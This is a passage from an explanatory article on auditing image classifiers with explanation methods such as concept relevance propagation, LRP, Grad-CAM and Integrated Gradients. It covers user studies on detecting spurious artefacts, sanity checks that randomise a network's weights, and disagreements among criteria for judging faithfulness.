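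The simplest repair would be to delete channel 361, but this could make the network worse at recognising pumas and spider webs. The reverse search found that the network also used the channel for these two classes, to detect the puma's whiskers and the threads of the web, which are legitimate features to rely on. Deleting the channel might not solve the original problem either, because at least five other channels also responded to the lettering on the safe.

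Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting each affected class separately, as Anders and colleagues proposed in their work on flaws in ImageNet. The correction would keep the channel in the network but exclude it from the score for "safe". This works if the channel has no valid use for that class, which seems plausible for safes but less so for mosquito nets, since a net's thin pale threads look much like a spider web's. Excluding the channel from the score for "mosquito net" might remove some of the net's influence along with the watermark's.

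A third option is to repair the data and retrain the network. The developer could use the list from the reverse search to remove the watermarks, or add similar lettering to pictures of every class so that the lettering no longer predicts the class. This is more work, but nobody has to decide which uses of a channel are valid. The repaired network might score lower on ImageNet's test pictures if they contain the same watermarks, as the horse classifier would have without its tags. An auditor should not mistake this for a loss of ability.

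The research group has continued this work. Fraunhofer HHI's web page *concept relevance propagation* (CRP) describes a cycle in which developers use the method to reveal spurious behaviour and then revise the model. It also reports that CRP exposed concepts that focus on the background in systems that locate objects in pictures.

### Channels with several concepts

All of this depends on each channel standing for one concept. Channel 361 roughly does, since lettering, whiskers and webs are all thin white lines, but channel 350 responded to cars as well as to coarse patterns such as reptile skin. A neuron or channel that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*.

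An auditor can miss a fault in a polysemantic channel. Suppose a channel responds to both door handles and watermarks, and the auditor looks at the eight highest-ranked pictures. If all eight show door handles, the auditor will approve the channel. To address this, Achtibat and colleagues make a separate list of RelMax pictures for each class that uses the channel. This would expose the watermark if it mattered mainly in classes without door handles. If both appeared in pictures of safes, the auditor could still miss the watermark in the list for "safe".

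Achtibat and colleagues also cite earlier studies as concluding that polysemantic units are rare in networks trained on ImageNet. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the CRP paper, reports clear examples in such networks. One neuron responded to both lipstick and boars, and another to both hairy dogs and mazes. A few examples don't refute the claim that such units are rare, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether the channel behind a particular decision is polysemantic.

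PURE tries to split such a neuron into "virtual" neurons with one concept each. It assumes that the neuron responds to each concept through different neurons in the layer below. For each of the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most, the software calculates what every neuron in the layer below contributed, as its activation multiplied by the gradient. Suppose two pictures both produce an activation of 4:

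| Picture | Contribution of a "fur" neuron | Contribution of a "straight lines" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hairy dog | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The pictures have identical activations but different contributions, so the software can sort them by contribution into a group of dogs and a group of mazes. It assigns any new picture to the group with the most similar contributions. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how alike two pictures are, to compare these groups with those from a rival method that sorts pictures by their activations across the layer. The pictures within each group were more alike when sorted by contribution.

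Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP similarity is only a stand-in for human judgement. The user also has to choose the number of groups beforehand, and the software will split a neuron in two even if it has only one concept. PURE starts from the pictures that activate the neuron most, a selection method that RelMax was meant to improve on. If the network uses a neuron mainly for something that activates it moderately, such as reptile skin in the case of channel 350, the 100 pictures may not include any examples of that use.

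### Concepts spread over several channels

One concept can also involve many channels, as the lettering on the safe did. CRP can handle a known group by keeping all its channels in the backward pass. To find such groups, Achtibat and colleagues compared where channels activate, using the cosine similarity of their activations:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a and b list the activations of two channels at every position in a picture. The value is 1 if the channels have the same pattern of activation and 0 if they are never active in the same place. The researchers averaged this value over the pictures that best represented each of the two channels.

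One group contained channels that all responded to buttons and keys. It would be tempting to treat them as a single "button" concept, but their relevance differed:

| Channel | RelMax pictures | For "remote control" | For "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| 357 | Computer keyboards | Evidence against | Evidence for |
| 446 | Round and square keys | Little or none | Little or none |

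Channel 446 mattered for a different class, typewriter keyboards. So channels that respond to the same part of a picture can have opposite effects on the network's answer, and an auditor who merged them because their activations were similar would lose that difference.

Another approach is to look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of channels, instead of individual channels. Suppose three channels have activations of 3, 3 and 0 for a dog and 3, 0 and 3 for a maze. The first channel responds to both. The combination "first plus second minus third" gives 6 for the dog and 0 for the maze, while "first minus second plus third" gives 0 and 6. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used such combinations to separate the concepts of polysemantic neurons, and report that the directions represented coherent features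 that people could understand.

Methods differ in how they find the directions. TCAV, an earlier method, trains a simple classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples and uses the direction it learns. This can help test a suspicion, but someone has to think of the concept first, and nobody would have collected examples of a watermark they had not noticed. A successor, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by grouping pieces of pictures. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) objects that both methods test a neuron's sensitivity to one concept at a time and do not break its response down into several concepts.

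Sparse autoencoders, now common in language model research, also learn directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions, often many more than the layer has neurons. Training penalises it for using more than a few directions at once, in the hope that each will have one meaning. Someone still has to name the directions, and the rewritten activations usually differ somewhat from the originals. Dreyer and colleagues similarly complain that searching image networks for directions often requires concepts defined beforehand or captures only part of what the layer represents. If that part leaves out the watermark, the auditor will not find it.

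CRP can complement these methods because, according to Achtibat and colleagues, it can also work with directions if the software combines the relevance of the channels involved. An auditor could therefore start with single channels, which need no further training, and turn to directions when the example pictures for a channel make no sense.

### Names, data and access

Achtibat and colleagues say the names they gave to channels reflect their own subjective understanding of the pictures. They could not interpret some channels. For a picture of a koala, several of the most relevant channels pointed to the animal's face, but the example pictures did not make clear what those channels detected there. They report that concepts were more distinct in networks with higher accuracy, and in VGG-type networks than in ResNets.

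Example pictures can still prevent mistakes. In a network that classified faces as male or female, the heatmap for a photograph of a woman showed evidence against "female" around her collar. The most relevant channels included two whose examples showed shirt collars, often with ties, so the network had apparently learned to associate this kind of clothing with men. Without the examples, a viewer might have blamed the collar's striking yellow colour. An auditor could test the clothing explanation by changing the collar's colour and then its shape. Similarly, an auditor could test the name "white lettering" by comparing white lettering with black lettering or white twigs. Software can also suggest names, but these need the same tests. Achtibat and colleagues tested separately, with 125 participants, whether people outside the laboratory read CRP explanations correctly.

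The method takes little computing time. For 50,000 pictures and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 (the layers made up of filters), preparing the example pictures took between 49 and 77 minutes, depending on the graphics card. Explaining a new picture using its most relevant channels then took less than a second. A person needs much longer to interpret the results. In one late layer of VGG-16, an average of 100 channels accounted for 95% of the relevance in favour of an answer, and someone would have to look at the examples for each. The test in which switching off 20 channels almost eliminated the network's confidence suggests that an auditor can get a fair idea from far fewer.

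The choice of layer also matters, because shortcuts in a ResNet let both information and relevance skip layers. In a ResNet-34, one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average and another only 0.6%. A developer who wanted to hide a fault could show the auditor an unimportant layer, so the auditor should choose both the layer and the LRP rules.

To do all of this, an auditor needs at least de facto white-box access and suitable pictures. The pictures don't have to come from the training data, and Achtibat and colleagues point out that using others can protect private data. But RelMax can only find uses of a channel that occur in the pictures it ranks. If the auditor had used a collection without watermarks, the examples for channel 361 would probably have shown whiskers and spider webs, and the channel would have looked harmless.

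## The black-border experiment: whether people read explanations correctly

An explanation helps an auditor only if the auditor understands it correctly. The researchers who interpreted the heatmaps of horses and the example pictures for safes had helped invent the methods, and most auditors will know far less about them. Achtibat and colleagues therefore tested concept relevance propagation (CRP) on 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

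### Two classifiers and a border

The researchers took two copies of VGG-16 that could already classify ImageNet pictures and trained each a little further. For one copy, they added a black border to the training pictures of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border helped predict the class. For the other, the control, they added the border to every picture, so it didn't help predict the class. The border was 9 pixels wide on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

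All the pictures in the experiment had the border. When the researchers cropped it out, the border-reliant classifier's score for the class fell by 31.2% on average, and by at least 20% in every case. The control classifier's score changed by less than 2%. The researchers therefore knew the right answer for each picture without relying on any explanation.

Each participant saw explanations from only one method, with 25 people per method. After reading instructions, they looked at 14 pictures, seven from each classifier, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Four groups saw a single heatmap for each picture. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels in a late layer, each with its own heatmap, example pictures and a suggested label in words.

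| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With CRP, participants correctly identified 89.1% of the cases in which the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% of those in which it had not. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% with Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, so participants using Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing.

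With every method, people were better at recognizing when the border influenced the classifier than when it didn't. This may be partly because some heatmaps assigned a lot of relevance to the border even for the control classifier. The question may also have made people suspicious of the border.

The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, although its small lead over the CRP group could be chance. More worrying, people who were right 52% of the time felt about as sure as people who were right 81% of the time. People's ratings of clarity were no better a guide to accuracy. CRP had the lowest rating, perhaps because it gave people so much to look at, as Achtibat and colleagues suggest. An audit team that chose the method its staff found clearest would have chosen LRP, whose group was wrong about 43% of the pictures.

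CRP's advantage may come partly from its written labels, as well as its heatmaps and examples. Software proposed the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a frame or an edge, a participant could answer correctly without understanding the rest of the explanation. No group saw CRP without labels, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the heatmaps and examples.

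The researchers also write that they chose 25 people per group so that CRP's lead would be statistically significant. If they kept adding people until it was, their p-values overstate the evidence. But CRP's lead over Grad-CAM was 17 percentage points, about 3.6 times its standard error, and adding people in this way is unlikely to explain a lead that large on its own.

### How many alarms would be right

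Half of the predictions in the experiment depended on the border. In a real audit, the share that depends on an artefact would probably be much lower. If it were 5%, or 50 of 1,000 predictions, false alarms about the other 950 could outnumber correct alarms, even if people read the explanations as well as they did in the experiment.

| | CRP | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected predictions flagged | 0.891 × 50 = 45 | 0.749 × 50 = 37 | 0.537 × 50 = 27 |
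| Unaffected predictions flagged | 0.274 × 950 = 260 | 0.474 × 950 = 450 | 0.503 × 950 = 478 |
| Alarms that are right | 45 of 305 = 15% | 37 of 487 = 8% | 27 of 505 = 5% |
| Affected predictions missed | 5 | 13 | 23 |

In general,

share of alarms that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − c)),

where p is the share of predictions that depend on the artefact, t is the share of those that people catch, and c is the share of the others that they clear. An alarm from a CRP reader makes it about three times as likely that the artefact mattered. An alarm from an Integrated Gradients reader leaves the probability almost where it was.

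This calculation applies the study's rates to a new setting, where they may not hold. Trained auditors might do better than people on Mechanical Turk, some of whom may have been doing other tasks for hours. People who expect a fault to be rare may raise fewer alarms, and a real artefact may be harder to see than a thick black border.

An auditor can also judge a whole classifier from several pictures, for example by reading seven CRP explanations and rejecting the classifier if at least five seem to show the border's influence. If the errors were independent, this rule would catch 97% of classifiers like the border-reliant one and wrongly reject 2% of those like the control. But the errors are probably not independent, because someone who misunderstands one explanation is likely to misunderstand the next in the same way.

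False alarms matter less if they are quick to check. With CRP, the auditor could crop the border from the 305 flagged pictures and rerun the classifier. But a short program could do the same for all 1,000 pictures and miss nothing, with only black-box access. As with the horse tag, explanations would be more valuable for raising the suspicion in the first place. The participants did not have to do that, because the researchers had told them which artefact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend that future studies examine the effect of such prior knowledge.

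### When nobody has named the artefact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag on the x-rays.

They planted such faults in models for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand x-rays, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added an artefact (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To check that a model had learned the fault, they added the artefact to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured the share it now assigned to the marked class. They called a model faulty if this share was above 85%, and sound if it was below 10% for every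 artefact and class.

The researchers scored how similar two heatmaps looked, with 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives average results for the tag on hand x-rays. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Maps compared | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
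| Faulty model on tagged pictures, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the sound model ignored it. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag and the most prone to false alarms. With a blurred background, the maps' similarity to the ideal map fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand x-rays, so these methods would have been little help even to someone who suspected the blur.

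The comparison on untagged pictures represents the situation of an auditor who has no picture containing the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such an auditor would not detect the fault from the maps. Their conclusion is convincing for Guided Backpropagation, because the two models' maps looked much the same. For the other two methods, the similarity was weak by the paper's own scale, so the faulty model's maps did look different. An auditor would find it hard to use this difference, though, because they usually have only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

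TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. It raised no false alarms about the sound models. When the researchers tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV's results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers also tried ACE, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

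Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. One of the explanation methods they tested, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. Another listed the training pictures that had most influenced the model's output. The table shows median ratings.

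| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's results clearly rejected the faulty model. Explanations were still of some use to people who weren't warned, whose median rating of the faulty model was 3 if they saw an explanation and 4 if they didn't. An auditor with such doubts might investigate further, but the doubts alone would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

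Researchers found the horse tag and the watermark on safes without knowing about them beforehand. In both cases, they were looking at pictures that contained the artefact and at explanations for a class it helped to predict. Adebayo and colleagues give the same conditions for using heatmaps to confirm a suspected artefact. An auditor is more likely to meet these conditions by chance when the artefact is common. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so an auditor who viewed 20 of them at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one tag. If the tag had been on one picture in 1,000, the chance would have been 2%.

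*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically than Adebayo and colleagues, that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type on this task. A method could score well and still fail in practice if people did not notice what its explanations contained.

Newer methods try to make the discovery depend less on luck. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that most methods for repairing a model assume that someone has already identified the spurious feature. Its own method breaks a model's activations down into concepts and uses gradients to look for suspicious ones, without labels for the bias. *S²COPE* (2026) describes software that puts candidate concepts into words. On 29,967 skin pictures, many of which contain coloured patches next to harmless lesions, it produced phrases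 such as "green circular patch" without any information about the patches. This would have spared the people in the dog-breed study the hardest step. However, the researchers used existing labels for the patches to decide which concepts to filter out, and an auditor facing an unknown artefact has no such labels.

Someone also has to decide whether an unusual concept is a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model's rare behaviour may be medically justified, so this decision often requires a domain expert.

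### When the background repeats

A black border or a hospital tag is easy to isolate in a picture and obviously irrelevant once someone sees it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested a less obvious fault. They showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from a simulated AI system. The explanation was five more pictures, which participants believed activated the system in a similar way. Participants then rated how well the system had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

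The researchers varied what the five pictures had in common with the original. If all five showed a person equally close to the tracks, the system had apparently used the distance. If they shared the original's background instead, it had apparently used the background, which has nothing to do with danger. A good auditor should therefore give higher ratings when the background varies.

| Feature | Average rating if all five pictures matched | Average rating if only two or three matched |
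|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The difference for the background was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 gave about the same rating either way, 14 preferred the repeated background and 5 preferred varied ones. When the distance to the tracks varied, participants as a group rated the system higher if the background stayed the same. They were favoring the wrong kind of match, even though an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on other pictures.

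These people may have noticed the repetition and considered it harmless. Müller and Klausing suggest that the people rated how much each feature matters for danger rather than how the system had used it. An audit could avoid some of this confusion by asking directly whether the system relied on the background, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the border. Subtler repetition, such as five different places that all happen to be sunny, would still be hard to notice.

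People can also mistake a strength for a fault. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 33 participants, in which some explanations used pictures of people doing various things on the tracks. The variety suggested that the system had learned the general idea of being on the tracks, but participants rated it about as low as when every picture showed the same wrong action. Both railway studies used novices and an imaginary system, so safety experts might judge differently.

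### Studies of experts and practitioners

Expertise may not solve the problem. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate studies with experts and lay people. Participants generally said that they understood the model's outputs, but the researchers saw signs of a mismatch between how people and the model made decisions. The black-border experiment is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well they understand an explanation.

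Some studies measure only the first step of an auditor's work. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to sets of example pictures and used one or two words to name the concepts they recognised. This test can show whether people agree on what a concept is, but not whether they would realise that a model should not be using it.

Concept explanations can also make people's decisions worse. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then derives its answer from them, so that users can check the list. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports evidence that errors in the list can lead people to reject correct answers. Letting people correct the list may reduce this. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations that use examples, as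 CRP does, often have the opposite effect and persuade people to rely on a model even when it is wrong. It also cites a survey that found user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results.

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) studied 16 AI researchers and practitioners, the participants who came closest to professional auditors. They checked explanations that AI models had written for their own answers to questions about pictures. The participants identified more potential problems with an interactive display of quality scores than with a spreadsheet-like tool, although some preferred the simpler tool for examining single cases. Some of these potential problems may have been false alarms, which were the main weakness of every method in the black-border experiment. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the written explanations may also be unfaithful.

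People given uninformative explanations can become worse at predicting a classifier's answers than people given none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this result from experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers from examples, including one with 242 participants and a classifier biased in how it told huskies from wolves.

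## The random-weights test: whether explanations depend on the model

Someone can read a heatmap correctly and still learn nothing about the model, because the heatmap might have looked the same whatever the model had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test for this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, drew the heatmaps again and checked whether they had changed. (Two of the researchers, Adebayo and Muelly, later worked on the study of hidden hospital tags on x-rays.)

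### Replacing what the network learned

The largest network in the study was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. The researchers worked back from the output in 17 steps, randomising one more block of layers each time, until none of the learned weights remained. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. After each step, they measured how similar the new heatmap was to the original, for instance by comparing how the two ranked the pixels by importance.

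| Method | What happened to the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Changed (passed) |
| Grad-CAM | Changed (passed) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed (failed) |
| Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the previous two | Hardly changed (failed) |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient × input | The pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once, but the outline of the object stayed visible |

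The last two methods gave mixed results because both multiply gradients by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so they get no relevance even if the gradients are random, and the digit remains visible.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the 2018 code that had made Guided Backpropagation look even worse than it was. The method still failed the test in their own runs, because its heatmaps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

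If a heatmap stays the same when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. Suppose a heatmap highlights the copyright notice on a horse picture. A network with random weights has not learned to associate the notice with horses, so if its heatmap highlights the notice too, the highlight must come from something else, such as the sharp edges of the letters. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model, and found that the two looked strikingly similar. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline was already in the photograph.

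The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A network trained this way has not learned what a zero looks like, but its Guided Backpropagation map for a zero still highlighted most of the digit.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If the heatmap changes when the weights are randomised, it depends on the weights somehow, but not necessarily in the right way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers more than this from a pass. It randomises the layers of a new kind of image model, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

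### Why some LRP maps ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues applied the test to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and several common LRP rules failed. The result also matters for concept relevance propagation (CRP), which uses the same rules.

The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions, so it represents each layer as a matrix with no negative numbers. Each column shows how the rule divides one neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below. Going back through several layers means multiplying their matrices. Suppose each layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). All the relevance for "cat" starts at the first neuron, and all the relevance for "dog" starts at the second.

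| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.000006 |

After one layer, the "cat" map gives more weight to the first input and the "dog" map to the second. After three layers, both give more weight to the first, and by the tenth the maps are practically identical. They converge because each new map is a weighted average of the same two columns, and such averages are closer together than the columns themselves. The later layers, which distinguish cat from dog, can then change only the map's overall strength, and software removes that difference when it rescales the map for display.

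Negative numbers can prevent this. With columns (1.4, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), which also each add up to 1, the gap grows from 1.2 to 1.44 to 1.73. But the relevances grow too, and Sixt and colleagues found that rules with strong enough negative terms produced rather noisy maps.

The maps converge more slowly in a real image network, because each filter covers a small area and relevance from distant parts of the picture mixes gradually. The researchers tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures. The table gives their results for LRP and uses the same sign convention for α and β as the section on the horse classifier.

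| Rule | Do the maps lose information from the later layers? |
|---|---|
| Basic | No |
| Z-plus (the same as alpha-beta with α = 1, β = 0) | Yes, fastest of all |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = −4 | Less in VGG-16, but considerably in ResNet-50 |
| Basic in the final dense layers, alpha-beta (α = 1 or 2) in the convolutional layers | In VGG-16, later layers can still brighten or dim whole regions but not change the detail; in ResNet-50, yes |

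The flat and w-squared rules also use only non-negative shares, though people mostly apply them only to the first layer. The gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same problem. Methods that use ordinary gradients, such as Integrated Gradients, or that only query the model, such as LIME, do not have this problem.

Sixt and colleagues also left the network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. It was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On one picture, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that few people had noticed this problem because the usual test pictures show only one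 kind of object, so even a map for the wrong class highlights something sensible.

In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule near the output and the z-plus rule in most other layers, much like the mixture in the last row of the table. Sixt and colleagues did not test CRP, which came later, but their result suggests which parts of it to trust. The relevance of a channel in a late layer has passed through few z-plus layers, so it should still depend on the class. This is supported by the experiment in which switching off the most relevant channels destroyed the network's confidence. The fine detail of a channel's heatmap has passed through many more z-plus layers, so two channels that are active in the same place may have similar heatmaps even if they detect different things. An auditor should rely more on their example pictures to tell them apart.

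### The reply from LRP's inventors

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended the methods that had failed the random-weights test. Several of these researchers had introduced LRP. They blurred the 30 patches that a heatmap ranked highest in each picture and measured how far the network's score fell, using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although they did worse on the random-weights test.

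They blame the random-weights test for this contradiction, partly because it rewards noise. For two maps A and B, one factor in the SSIM is

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and c is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A program that ignored the network and printed new random pixels each time would therefore pass with a near-perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

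Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the network as it was. If the early layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the later weights are, so a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after randomisation. In a ResNet, information can skip a randomised layer, and the researchers found that the network's outputs before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group contributes more only about 6% of the time under random weights.

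The test's result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used artificial pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures as well as plain gradients did.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Their argument is convincing, and it rules out choosing a method because its maps changed the most. It does not rebut the result for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", because Sixt and colleagues obtained those maps from an intact network. It also does not affect the mathematics of repeated multiplication.

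Both sides can be right about LRP. On a photograph of a single dog, a map that highlights whatever activates the network strongly will highlight the dog, and blurring the dog will lower the score for "dog". The map then does well in Binder and colleagues' experiment even if the map for "cat" would look the same. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets such maps as representing the information the network used in its decision rather than a score for each input. An auditor who wants to know why a network chose one class over another can draw a second LRP map for the other class. If the two maps look the same, neither explains the choice.

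### Deleting the important parts

Binder and colleagues' experiment is a deletion test, the most common way to measure faithfulness. It removes or alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Unlike the random-weights test, it examines the model the auditor cares about.

There are several criteria for faithfulness, and they can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three of them in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls after deleting the features named in the explanation, so a large fall is good. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls after keeping only those features, so a small fall is good. Suppose a program rates film reviews, starting from a score of 0.5. It adds 0.3 if a review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and 0.1 if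 it contains "recommended". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

| Explanation | Score without the word | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "recommended" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Recommended" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and "superb" is better by sufficiency. Both measures are valid because "superb" is enough for a high score, but "brilliant" can replace it. The third measure, infidelity, tests whether the attributions predict how much the score changes when the input changes. In the invented credit score, the Shapley value for the short address history was −17.5, but a longer history would have raised the applicant's score by 25 points. The squared error for that change is 7.5², or about 56.

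Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which test to use. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. They find that this setting justifies some choices in one bank's proposed procedure but does not settle others. Even a well-chosen test may not be enough, because a party that controls a system can also manipulate its explanations.

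Deletion tests share a more basic weakness with methods such as LIME. They alter pictures in ways that make them unlike the training data, so the score may fall because of the alteration itself. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because these keep the original colours, but they admit that the altered pictures are still somewhat implausible and that a different alteration would give different measurements. They add that a network with randomised weights is even less realistic.

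A procedure called ROAR deletes the highest-ranked features and retrains the network from scratch, so that it is tested on the same kind of altered pictures it was trained on. Sixt and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking in ROAR. But the retrained network is not the one under audit, and it may have learned to use features that the original ignored.

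*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training the model on the same kinds of changes that will later be used to test its explanations, such as replacing a word with a blank. It calls an attribution faithful if the scores predict the effects of a set of these changes within a stated tolerance. This removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but an auditor cannot use the method on a finished model that was not trained this way.

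### What an attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be useless for common tasks even if the software computes them perfectly. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

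Two credit scores with a single input, years at the current address, show the difficulty.

| Years at address | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 |
| 10 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 51 | 49 |

Any complete method must give the applicant's ten years an attribution of +10 under both scores, because both scores are 10 points above the baseline. Another year would raise score A but lower score B, so an applicant who knows only the attribution cannot tell which effect another year would have.

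The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. The sensitivity of the decision is the chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and its specificity is the chance of correctly reporting a rise. In the worst case over all the models allowed,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

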